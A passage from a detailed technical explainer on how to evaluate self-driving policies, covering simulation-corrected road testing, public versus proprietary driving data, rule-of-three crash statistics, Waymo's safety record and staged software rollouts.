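Luo and colleagues still rely on road tests, but they use the correlation with simulation to correct for chance in which tests they happened to run. They do this with a standard statistical method called control variates.

Suppose that an engineer wants to know how much room a policy leaves on average when it passes another vehicle. In 100 road runs the average is 10.0 metres. The simulator reruns those 100 scenes and gets 9.0. It also runs 10,000 further scenes of the same general kind and gets 8.5. The 100 road scenes were therefore easier than usual, by half a metre on the simulator's scale, and the road average is probably too high. The corrected estimate is

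road average − b × (simulated average on the paired scenes − simulated average on the extra scenes).

With b = 0.9, this gives 10.0 − 0.9 × (9.0 − 8.5) = 9.55 metres. If the simulator were a metre too low everywhere, the answer would be the same, because the error cancels in the subtraction. The engineer estimates b from the paired runs, and its value depends on how strongly the road result changes with the simulated one.

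The gain depends on the correlation r. With n paired runs and N extra simulated runs, the best choice of b multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − r²·N / (n + N).

For n = 100, N = 10,000 and r = 0.9, r² is 0.81 and N/(n + N) is 0.990, so the factor is 0.198. Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, so the 100 road runs are worth 100/0.198, or about 505. More simulation would add very little. Even with an unlimited number of simulated runs, the figure would only rise to 526. A better simulator would help far more:

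| Correlation between simulation and road | What 100 road runs are worth, with 10,000 extra simulated runs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 505 |
| 0.99 | 3,378 |

In NVIDIA's tests, adding 781 simulated scenes for the intersections and 423 for the bends reduced the variance of the estimates by between 69.5% and 82.9%. For the distance from the middle of the lane on bends, the paper states a reduction of 74.3%, but the rounded variances beside it imply about 92%. At intersections, the 138 drives combined with simulation estimated the average closest distance as precisely as 807 drives would have alone. NVIDIA's claim that AlpaSim cut the variance of road measurements "by up to 83%" refers to this result, which describes how much more precisely the company could estimate an average, not how closely the simulator matched reality.

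The method barely worked in another test in the same paper, in which a four-legged robot, with a policy trained by RL in simulation, had to walk at commanded speeds. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between its simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The team then used some of the pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the pairs used for training could no longer contribute to the estimate, so the overall reduction was only about 6%. The paper equates that with 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the reduction is equivalent to closer to 6% more tests.

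This is only one robot, but its policy was the only one in the paper described as trained by RL in the same simulator later used to test it.

### Why a new policy needs new road runs

A correlation between simulated and real results is specific to the policy and simulator used to measure it, so it may not hold after a software update. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 91% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones, and the updated policy succeeds in 97% of simulated runs. An engineer who applies the correction from the old road runs would expect 96% on the road. That is right only if the update left the one-point gap unchanged, which the engineer cannot confirm in simulation.

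The gap between simulator and road scores will tend to grow because engineers choose policies partly by their simulator scores. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies have road scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulator adds an error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 3 and unrelated to how well the policy drives. Simulator and road scores then have a fairly high correlation of 0.71. But the candidate with the highest simulator score will, on average, be about 14 points above the mean in the simulator and only about 7 above it on the road, because half of its simulator lead is error.

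RL searches much harder than choosing among 1,000 ordinary candidates does, and can find behaviour that none of them would show, such as steering by the smears in comma.ai's reprojected images. The critics' objection is strongest here, because a team might measure an excellent correlation between simulator scores and road performance over ordinary policies, then train the policy it wants to release in the same simulator and find that the correlation doesn't hold for it.

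A team can reduce the problem by training in one simulator and testing in another, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did with Gigaflow. This works to the extent that the two simulators are inaccurate in different ways. nuPlan, Waymax and NAVSIM's second version can all use IDM for traffic, so a policy that has learned to rely on IDM's braking could score well on all three.

Engineers can also test why a policy scores well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that removes a pedestrian from a real camera image and compares the policy's plans before and after. If the policy plans to slow down in both cases, it was probably responding to something other than the pedestrian, perhaps the crossing. A policy that brakes for people can get the same average score as one that brakes at places where people are common. However, the test shows only how the plan changes, not what happens when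 the car follows it.

Fresh paired runs are the most direct check. If they show that the correlation for the new policy has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, the control-variate estimate remains essentially unbiased, but 100 road runs combined with simulator data now give the precision of 110 road runs alone, instead of 505. An engineer who assumed the correlation was still 0.9 without measuring it would report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

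### Rare crashes

Luo and colleagues' method estimates averages. They say that safety also requires measuring rare, severe outcomes, which the method doesn't yet cover. The method also assumes that the road runs are a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive, but test teams often seek out difficult situations.

A crash that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of not occurring in 100 paired road runs. If none occurs, the road results have no variation to correlate with the simulator's, and the best estimate of b is zero. The formula then gives no weight to the simulator's 10,000 extra runs, even if they include a dozen crashes, and returns a crash rate of zero. A correlation of 0.995 for the distance to other vehicles doesn't solve this problem, because the simulator could reproduce that distance almost perfectly in ordinary traffic and still leave out the motorcycle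 behind the van.

The correlation between simulated and real crashes may be low even when there is enough data to measure it. Suppose the simulator reproduces half of the real crashes and adds one false alarm for each crash it misses. The correlation is then about 0.5, and 100 road runs combined with simulation give an estimate as precise as 133 road runs alone. If a crash happens once in 10,000 runs, the expected number of crashes is about one hundredth in either 100 or 133 runs.

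## Whether public datasets can stand in for company logs and deployed fleets

A university team with one test car will probably never record a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs, so most outside researchers work from recordings that companies have released. Waymo has hundreds of times as much recorded driving as any of the main public datasets. It can argue that only its own logs cover the roads and situations its vehicles meet and the sensors they carry. Advocates of open data reply that anyone can repeat a test on public recordings, whereas only Waymo can check a result that depends on its logs.

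### Three tiers of driving data

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which supplies the scenes for Waymax and the realism contest, has contained the same 103,354 clips since 2021 (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*), so its driving is at least five years old. *Argoverse 2* (2023) presents 250,000 clips from a self-driving fleet, which Wilson, Qi and colleagues prepared mostly while working at Argo AI. nuPlan comes from the robotaxi developer Motional. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) announced 1,500 hours of driving in *nuPlan*, but Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) give 1,282 hours in *Towards learning-based planning*. NVIDIA's dataset is the largest of the four, with 310,895 clips from more than 2,500 cities.

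Companies rarely describe their private logs in detail. One exception is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Waymo's networks improve with data and computing power. The paper lists 447,000 hours of driving, although its 59.8 million half-minute segments would add up to 498,000 hours. For deployed vehicles, the table uses the mileage in TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

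| | Public datasets | Company log (Waymo's 2025 study) | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 574 hours (Waymo Open Motion), 763 (Argoverse 2), 1,282 (nuPlan), 1,727 (NVIDIA) | 447,000 hours, 5.6 million miles | Over 200 million rider-only miles (Waymo); 1 million unsupervised miles (Tesla's claim) |
| Length of recordings | 11 seconds (Argoverse 2), 20 seconds (Waymo, NVIDIA) | 30 seconds, cut from nearly 6 million drives | Whole journeys |
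| Sensor data | Cameras and lidar for all clips (NVIDIA) or for 128 hours (nuPlan); mainly tracked positions in the other two | Tracked positions and maps | Held by the companies |
| Places | 25 countries (NVIDIA); Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore (nuPlan); six US cities each (the other two) | US cities, including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles | 14 areas (Waymo); mainly Austin (Tesla) |
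| Choice of scenes | Picked for interest (Waymo, Argoverse 2); no night or heavy rain (nuPlan) | Sampled, then filtered for interest and variety | Passenger trips; Tesla's total may include testing |
| Takeovers and crashes | No takeovers in nuPlan, because people drove | No takeovers, because people drove | Real crashes, with no driver on board to prevent them in rider-only miles |
| Who can check | Anyone who accepts the licence | Waymo | The companies; outsiders can see the cars and official filings |

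At the average American collision rate, the cars that recorded the four public datasets would have had about 0.3 crashes in total. The cars in Waymo's log would have had about 28, or fewer if trained safety drivers crash less often than average. Waymo's study also used no recordings of automated driving, so it leaves out the moments when a safety driver had to correct the software, which are probably among the most useful recordings a company has.

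### How much the extra recordings help

Baniodeh's team trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. This was supervised learning, with no reward. As the team spent more computing power C on training, the prediction error followed

error = a·Cᵇ + L,

where a, b and L are fitted constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows and the error approaches L. With ten times the computing power, the best choice was a network about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

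The researchers then gave each network a route and let it drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Larger training budgets led to steadily fewer failures. Waymo concludes that companies can improve driving by adding data and computing power, but this result comes from simulation. The failure count measures resemblance to human driving as well as safety, since a car that drives safely still fails if it goes much more slowly than the human did.

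Public datasets may be large enough for smaller projects. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a behaviour-cloned policy improved little after about 20,000 scenes, a fifth of the number in Waymo's public dataset. An RL policy had nearly stopped improving by 10,000 scenes. This makes sense because an RL policy can drive each scene many times in different ways.

These results are compatible with Waymo's. Waymo enlarged its networks along with the data, and its error curve was also flattening. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that overlapping examples, a still limited dataset and a basic description of each scene contributed to the flattening. An average score can also level off while rare failures remain, because most scenes are easy. A hundred more examples of an unusual roadworks layout might prevent a crash without visibly changing the average.

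### Short clips and tidy traffic

Short clips can hide failures that take minutes to develop. An overly cautious policy might wait at an unprotected left turn for three minutes, until the queue behind it blocks the previous junction, but in a 20-second clip the wait would look reasonable. Each clip also starts with the car where the recording vehicle was, which removes any error the policy has built up. NVIDIA's dataset divides 1,727 hours of driving into 310,895 clips, so a policy tested on it is reset about every 20 seconds, whereas a robotaxi has to complete a whole journey without a reset.

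Waymo's study also used short segments, but Waymo can cut longer ones from its original drives, while outsiders cannot extend a clip that ends after 11 seconds.

The labels in public recordings are also better than the information a car has while driving. If a van hides a motorcycle for a second, software that processes the recording afterwards can use later frames to work out where the motorcycle went, but a policy on the road has to act before those frames exist. Waymo's motion data and nuPlan's labels both come from this kind of offline processing.

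To test how much detection errors affect planning, Karnchanachari and colleagues added errors to the positions and sizes of objects in nuPlan, basing the size of the errors on the difference between live and offline detections. In traffic that reacted to it, a planner trained by imitation saw its score fall only from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained on the noisy data scored just 0.59, even when tested with the same kind of noise. Small position errors therefore seem fairly harmless at test time, but accurate labels are useful for training. The test only altered objects that the software had detected, so it could not show what happens when the car misses a motorcycle altogether.

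nuPlan also infers the state of traffic lights from how cars move. If cars are crossing the junction, the software labels their light green. A recorded driver who ran a red light could therefore turn it green in the dataset, and a policy would learn from that scene that the driver had done nothing wrong.

Smoothing may change how vehicles in recorded data appear to drive. Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis and the traffic around them in Phoenix from a helicopter, then compared the vehicles' movements with Waymo's public data. Of 38 cases in which a car braked to a stop behind another, five differed markedly from the patterns in Waymo's data. The team also found that when human drivers queued at traffic lights, the second car crossed the line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first in Waymo's data, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older traffic-camera study.

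Zhang's team concludes that Waymo's dataset contains too few short gaps and too little hard braking. A policy trained on it could therefore depend on having more time to react than real traffic allows. Smoothing is only one possible cause, because the helicopter footage dates from 2023 and covers one area, while Waymo's clips come from several cities before 2021. The robotaxis in Phoenix also started moving sooner behind other cars than any in Waymo's dataset, which could reflect newer software, but the team measured only seven of them.

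### From a selected test set to the road

Engineers choose difficult scenes because they learn little about a policy from an hour on an empty road. Wilson's team favoured unusual situations over what it called "easy miles". But a policy's failure rate on selected scenes can be thousands of times higher than its rate on the road, and comparing two policies on those scenes may rank them in the wrong order.

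*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happened with one public Waymo dataset of rare events, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds in the road. The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds, with images from eight cameras. (That would be 22 hours, although the paper puts the total at about 12.) In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, the selection software picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of what it found, or about 0.03% of the original driving.

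To estimate the failure rate on the road, an engineer has to weight each kind of scene by how common it is:

road failure rate = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

For each kind of scene, w is its share of all driving and f is the policy's failure rate in it. In this example, rare scenes make up 0.03% of driving, as in Xu's trial, and all other scenes count as ordinary. The failure rates below are invented, and the last row assumes 20-second clips.

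| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in rare scenes | 10% | 5% |
| Failures in ordinary scenes | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Failures on the road | 0.013% | 0.0215% |
| Average driving time between failures | 43 hours | 26 hours |

Policy B fails about 65% more often than policy A on the road because it does worse in ordinary scenes. The selected test set leaves those scenes out, so policy B looks twice as good there. Reweighting policy A's 10% failure rate without including its failures in ordinary scenes would give 0.003%, less than a quarter of its true rate.

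The failure rate on ordinary clips is hard to measure because it is so low. If a policy drives 1,000 ordinary clips without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the usual statistical rule, which is 100 times what the rare scenes contribute. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clips without a failure, or 167 hours of driving. NVIDIA's dataset has ten times that many clips, but only a small fraction are available as AlpaSim scenes. An engineer would also need to know how closely the clips match the driving the fleet will do.

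The weights also contain errors. Xu and colleagues had people review only the scenes the software picked, so any difficult scene it missed counts as ordinary driving. Rare scenes may therefore make up more than 0.03% of Waymo's miles. Their share could also be quite different for a fleet in another city. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of scene that the test set doesn't contain.

### Driving another company's car

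Waymo's study measured how much a network can learn about driving one car from observing other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks on the movements of surrounding road users, excluding Waymo's own car, then tested how well the networks predicted that car's movements. Ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles of demonstrations from Waymo's own car.

This undermines the strongest version of the companies' argument, since a fleet developer could benefit from other people's driving. But the comparison was easy because Waymo's car had recorded all the observed traffic, on the same roads and with the same sensors. Another company's dataset would differ in both, and the researchers say they would still have to test data pooled from different vehicles.

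Where the data was collected matters too. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on driving from Las Vegas and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. In reactive traffic it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit, so a policy trained on the Detroit data would have far fewer chances to learn how they move.

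A policy also copies the driving style of the recording car. In Waymo's public motion data, that car was often driven by Waymo's software from before 2021, so a policy that imitates it partly learns to drive like that older software. Motional used human drivers throughout nuPlan so that planners would not learn the faults of automated driving. But Motional asked those drivers to drive safely, and they drove a Chrysler minivan, so a lorry that copied their braking would stop too late.

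Some policies developed with public tools have driven real vehicles, including policies that Osiński's and Huang's teams trained in CARLA. But in those experiments, neither team tested whether a policy trained on recordings from Waymo, Motional or NVIDIA could drive another organization's car.

### What the licences allow

A licence may prevent a carmaker from using public data in its products, even if the data suit its vehicles. The Waymo Open Dataset's licence defines non-commercial purposes as research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experimentation, and excludes work intended primarily for commercial advantage. When the dataset launched, Inverse's *Waymo's Huge Self-Driving Car Dataset Could Help Researchers Toward Level 5* reported that the licence would forbid carmakers to use the data in commercial vehicles.

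Company researchers can still experiment with the data. Waymo's example is someone at a technology company who develops algorithms on internal systems that don't serve customers. Free robotaxi rides would probably still fall under the restriction, because the licence counts a system as "production" if it mainly serves customers or other outsiders, whether or not they pay. Waymo invites anyone who needs different terms to contact it.

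Argoverse 2's Creative Commons licence prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. NVIDIA is more permissive, stating in *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* that its data support commercial as well as non-commercial research. Its revocable licence lets users develop automated and assisted driving internally, provided they use NVIDIA technology. That permission may not cover selling cars with the finished network, so a manufacturer would need to settle that point before building a product around the dataset.

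### What companies have said about reinforcement learning

Companies could use RL to train the policies they deploy, but their public statements are easy to misread. A company that trains on human driving may or may not add RL afterwards, and one that tests in simulation may not train there. Training in simulation doesn't always involve RL either. For example, comma.ai trains its driver-assistance policy in simulation without it. NVIDIA also trains Alpamayo in closed loop with a method called RoaD, which it says needs much less data than traditional RL.

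Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* that Tesla uses a neural network trained on video of human driving. This identifies the source of Tesla's data but doesn't show whether Tesla applies RL later. Baidu told Reuters that it already uses its simulator, Apollo World, to train its robotaxi fleet, and that the system can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. Both statements could be equally true if Baidu trained by imitation, as comma.ai does.

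The other companies' research is no clearer about what their cars use. Waymo's BC-SAC used RL only in simulation, and Waymo's scaling study used no RL. Wayve's 2018 RL experiment took place on a private road. Mobileye researchers published a paper on RL for driving in 2016, and Karnchanachari and colleagues list it among studies that relied on simulation. Reuters mentions Pony.ai and Momenta only as competitors of Baidu.

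None of this rules out RL at any of the seven companies. To show that a deployed policy depends on RL, a company would have to identify the software version in its cars and explain what RL changed. Comparing the policy before and after RL would be even more convincing, especially if done on the road.

### What outsiders can test

Public benchmarks can produce results that their creators might not have wanted. Motional built nuPlan to encourage learned planners, but a mostly rule-based planner won its first challenge with an overall score of 0.895. The runner-up, which combined a learned planner with a conventional optimiser, scored 0.875. Other researchers can download the nuPlan data and investigate the result. They can't download Waymo's 447,000 hours of data, so they have to trust the company's account of which scenes it chose and how it counted failures.

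Opening a company's log to outsiders would not settle every dispute, because a policy built for different sensors might fail on it for reasons that would never arise in the car it was designed for. An independent test on the company's own vehicles would avoid this problem, but it needs the company's cooperation. Without that, outsiders can observe a fleet on public roads. Zhang's team did this in Phoenix without access to the robotaxis' software or sensor data, but it needed a helicopter and recorded only 38 examples of a car braking to a stop behind another. By comparison, Waymo has told California's regulator that it provides more than 450,000 rider-only trips a week.

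## How much road evidence a fleet needs before and after release

Waymo's cars have now driven enough that anyone can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. A company about to release its first driverless car has no such record but must still decide how much evidence is enough.

One view is that only miles on public roads can show whether a fleet is safe enough, because every other test rests on assumptions that only the road can check. Critics say that serious crashes are too rare for a test fleet to measure, so they also want simulation, track tests and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research institute RAND, contains the critics' best-known calculation of how long the necessary driving would take.

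### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a certain kind of event, such as a death, in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

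p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It also gave the limit of one intervention every 3.3 km for VISTA's ten clean kilometres.

The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

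Those figures only show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", and add that other methods may not remove the uncertainty either.

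The rule requires far fewer miles for more common events. The table shows what one could conclude from one million clean miles in Austin, Texas. Its last three rows use the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the city.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Chance that an average human driver would have none in a million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
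| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 99% | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 84% | 18 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 2.53 | 8% | 1.2 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.35 | 4% | 0.9 million |

A million miles without an injury would therefore be fair evidence that a fleet injures people less often than the average driver there, but almost no evidence about deaths, since it couldn't rule out a death rate 275 times that of human drivers.

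Tesla claimed a million unsupervised robotaxi miles in September 2026. According to TechRadar, it had claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" in late July, but TechRadar quotes no similar statement about the full million. If "notable" meant any injury, the July claim would show only that the injury rate was below 7.9 per million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate in Austin. The claim would prove very little if "notable" meant only serious injuries. TechRadar estimates that Tesla is adding 148,000 miles a week, and at that pace the fleet would need about two more years to reach 18 million miles.

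Mileage reported without a crash count is even weaker evidence. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that more than 1,500 vehicles in a Beijing test zone have covered over 70 million km of "safe testing", but gives no crash rate. The zone also tests delivery vehicles and street sweepers, so it is unclear how much of this driving resembles a taxi's.

In RAND modelling cited by Waymo, deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for a much safer version. This argument for early release holds only if the cars are already safer than human drivers, and a company can't establish by driving before release that they cause fewer deaths.

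### Waymo's 220 million miles

Through March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a separate calculation that treats Waymo's count as random and the human benchmark as exact.

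| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The rate of crashes between vehicles at intersections in which an airbag deployed was 91% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 76% to 98%. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than people in any type of crash. The newer figures use the same approach but come from the company's own website.

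The results for individual cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three cities because it had no such crashes there.

| City | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
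| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

By the rule of three, only the Los Angeles record shows that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer serious injuries than human drivers are. In Atlanta, an average human driver would have had a 29% chance of covering the same distance without being involved in a serious injury.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Even if nobody had died in 220.6 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, still above RAND's figure of 1.09.

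Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers was in front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 73 that caused an injury, where human drivers would have had 139. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, so many may involve a human who ran into the back of a robotaxi. Even then, a policy that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to the crash, even if the human driver is legally at fault.

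### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The company says it includes them because it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard, but police don't record how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate reliably.

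Insurance data are a partial substitute. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than the newest ones, which have better safety equipment. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo says the study is under peer review.

Location makes a bigger difference. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.70 and 0.57. Comparing the San Francisco cars with the Phoenix benchmark would show a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Waymo adjusts for location within each city by giving more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day because the public mileage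 data are annual averages.

The injury comparison also depends on a correction for crashes not reported to the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes them too low and Waymo's results look slightly worse than they should.

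A simpler mistake is to compare a fleet's crash rate with the national rate of crashes instead of the rate of vehicles involved in crashes, which can make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles involved in crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is with the 3.3 figure.

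Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, with nobody on board to injure. This must lower the injury figures a little, but it can't lower the airbag figures, which fell by about as much.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. The count includes only three serious crashes, so two more would raise Waymo's rate by two thirds, though the reduction would still be 90%. Another limit analysts have raised is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

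Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with a different benchmark. They can't do this for Tesla's million miles from the total alone.

### What the record says about a learned policy

A fleet's crash rate depends on more than its driving policy. Waymo's also depends on lidar, maps, speed limits, the choice of streets and remote staff who advise a car when it encounters something unusual. A separate safety system that brakes could prevent crashes that a mediocre policy would otherwise cause, and a faulty sensor could cause crashes even with an excellent policy.

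The 94% reduction is therefore not evidence for or against RL. Outsiders also can't compare fleets that use RL with fleets that don't, because companies' statements about training don't make clear which deployed policies depend on RL. A company could isolate RL's effect by installing an RL policy in a randomly chosen half of its cars and keeping the rest of the system the same.

At Waymo's rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, an experiment comparing two policies would need about 2.1 billion miles with each to reliably detect a 10% reduction. Even if RL halved the rate, each policy would need about 66 million miles.

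The rule of three assumes that the risk per mile stays the same. A software update can change that risk, so strictly speaking, the mile count for the new version starts again at zero. Waymo's total combines every version of its software and hardware since it began driving without human drivers, and the company says that dividing the miles more finely would weaken the statistics.

Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they know what the update changed. For example, if it affects only unprotected left turns and a car normally makes one every ten miles, the car would need a million miles of normal driving to make 100,000 of them. On a test route with one every half mile, it would need only 50,000 miles. The team saves 95% of the driving, provided that the car's behavior in all other situations stayed the same. That is a reasonable assumption if the update changed a rule that applies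 only to left turns, but it is much riskier for a neural network, because further RL changes weights that the network may also use on a straight road.

Waymo says it doesn't use past crash rates to decide whether a new version is ready. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and separately reviews whether the safety case is sound. After release, it uses the crash record to check this process. This is a sensible use of the miles driven by earlier versions, since a process that has produced several safe versions is more likely to produce another. But it depends heavily on the quality of the process, which outsiders can see much less clearly than the crashes.

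### Releasing an update in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages, each with a rule for when to stop the release. The example here uses invented mileages and limits for a policy that RL has made quicker at unprotected left turns.

The engineers first run the update on recent recordings from the fleet, including every crash, near miss and complaint. The replay takes only computing time and covers current roadworks and weather. Recorded traffic can't brake in response to the updated car, so the engineers review the collisions and discard those that a real driver would have avoided. They stop the release if the update causes even one credible collision that the current version avoided.

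The next stage is silent running, or shadow mode. The update runs on the computers of ordinary fleet cars and receives live sensor data, but its commands go into a log instead of to the steering and brakes. The current version, or a human, keeps driving. Engineers might find in the log that at one junction the update would have pulled out 1.4 seconds before the active driver did, with a motorcycle 30 metres away. Silent running also exposes the update to dirty lenses, late messages and missed detections, the kind of problems that appeared only on the real cars on Interstate 24.

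The test is still open-loop, so the log can't show what the motorcyclist would have done next. The team therefore reviews the disagreements and stops if it finds one that would probably have led to a crash. It might also stop if, more than once in 1,000 hours, the update takes too long to choose an action.

In supervised driving, the update controls a car with a trained employee at the wheel. The employee prevents most crashes, so engineers examine each takeover and estimate what would have happened without it. They stop the test if they conclude that someone would have been injured. If 30,000 miles pass without such a takeover, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 miles. Human drivers in Austin have an injury crash about once every 300,000 miles, so this stage can expose a bad update but is too short to show that an update is as safe as a person.

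The company then installs the update in a small part of the driverless fleet, perhaps 50 cars that it picks at random. The remaining cars keep the old version and provide a fair comparison. At 200 miles a day each, the 50 cars cover a million miles in 100 days. At Waymo's current rate they would have 0.71 injury crashes in that time. The team decides to stop at three:

| Effect of the update on injury crashes | Chance of stopping within 1 million miles (limit of 3) | Chance of stopping within 10 million miles (limit of 13) |
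|---|---|---|
| No change | 4% | 3% |
| Rate doubles | 17% | 66% |

After a million miles, the rule would usually fail to flag an update that had doubled the number of injuries. The team can respond faster by also counting more common events, such as hard braking, minor scrapes and calls to remote staff. These counts help only if they rise when serious crashes do. Hard braking might not, because a policy that brakes late could make fewer hard stops and have more crashes.

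The company might expand the release in the same way, from 5% of the fleet to 20% and then to all of it, adding cities and seasons as it goes. The limit might be 13 injury crashes in the first 10 million miles. The company should keep the old version on every car so that it can switch back quickly. Waymo, which says it drives millions of miles a week, would cover 10 million miles in a few weeks, but Tesla would need more than a year at the mileage TechRadar estimates.

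### When every car has the same fault

A faulty update puts the same mistake in every car that receives it. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. Waymo updated the software and filed its first recall the following February.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because its software could let them drive past a school bus showing flashing red lights. American drivers have to stop for these buses. The Austin school district counted about 20 such incidents that school year. Waymo had updated its fleet before it filed the recall, but the district said some of the incidents happened after the update.

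The injury statistics would not have revealed this fault, because they include an illegal pass of a school bus only if the car hits a child, which rarely happens. School buses also run only at certain hours on certain days. A version that drove ten million miles during the summer holidays could have a perfect record with school buses because it had met almost none. Every car could then make the same mistake on the first day of term.

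The rule of three is too optimistic when the miles are not independent. A thousand cars that each drive 1,000 miles on dry summer days cover a million miles but provide no evidence about snow. For faults that depend on a season, a holiday or a power cut, the number of different occasions matters more than the mileage. This is a good reason to expand a fleet slowly, even when a large one could collect the miles in a week.

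An update can also fix a fault across the whole fleet, but the Austin district's complaint suggests that the fix needs its own evidence that it works.

### What regulators require of a simulator

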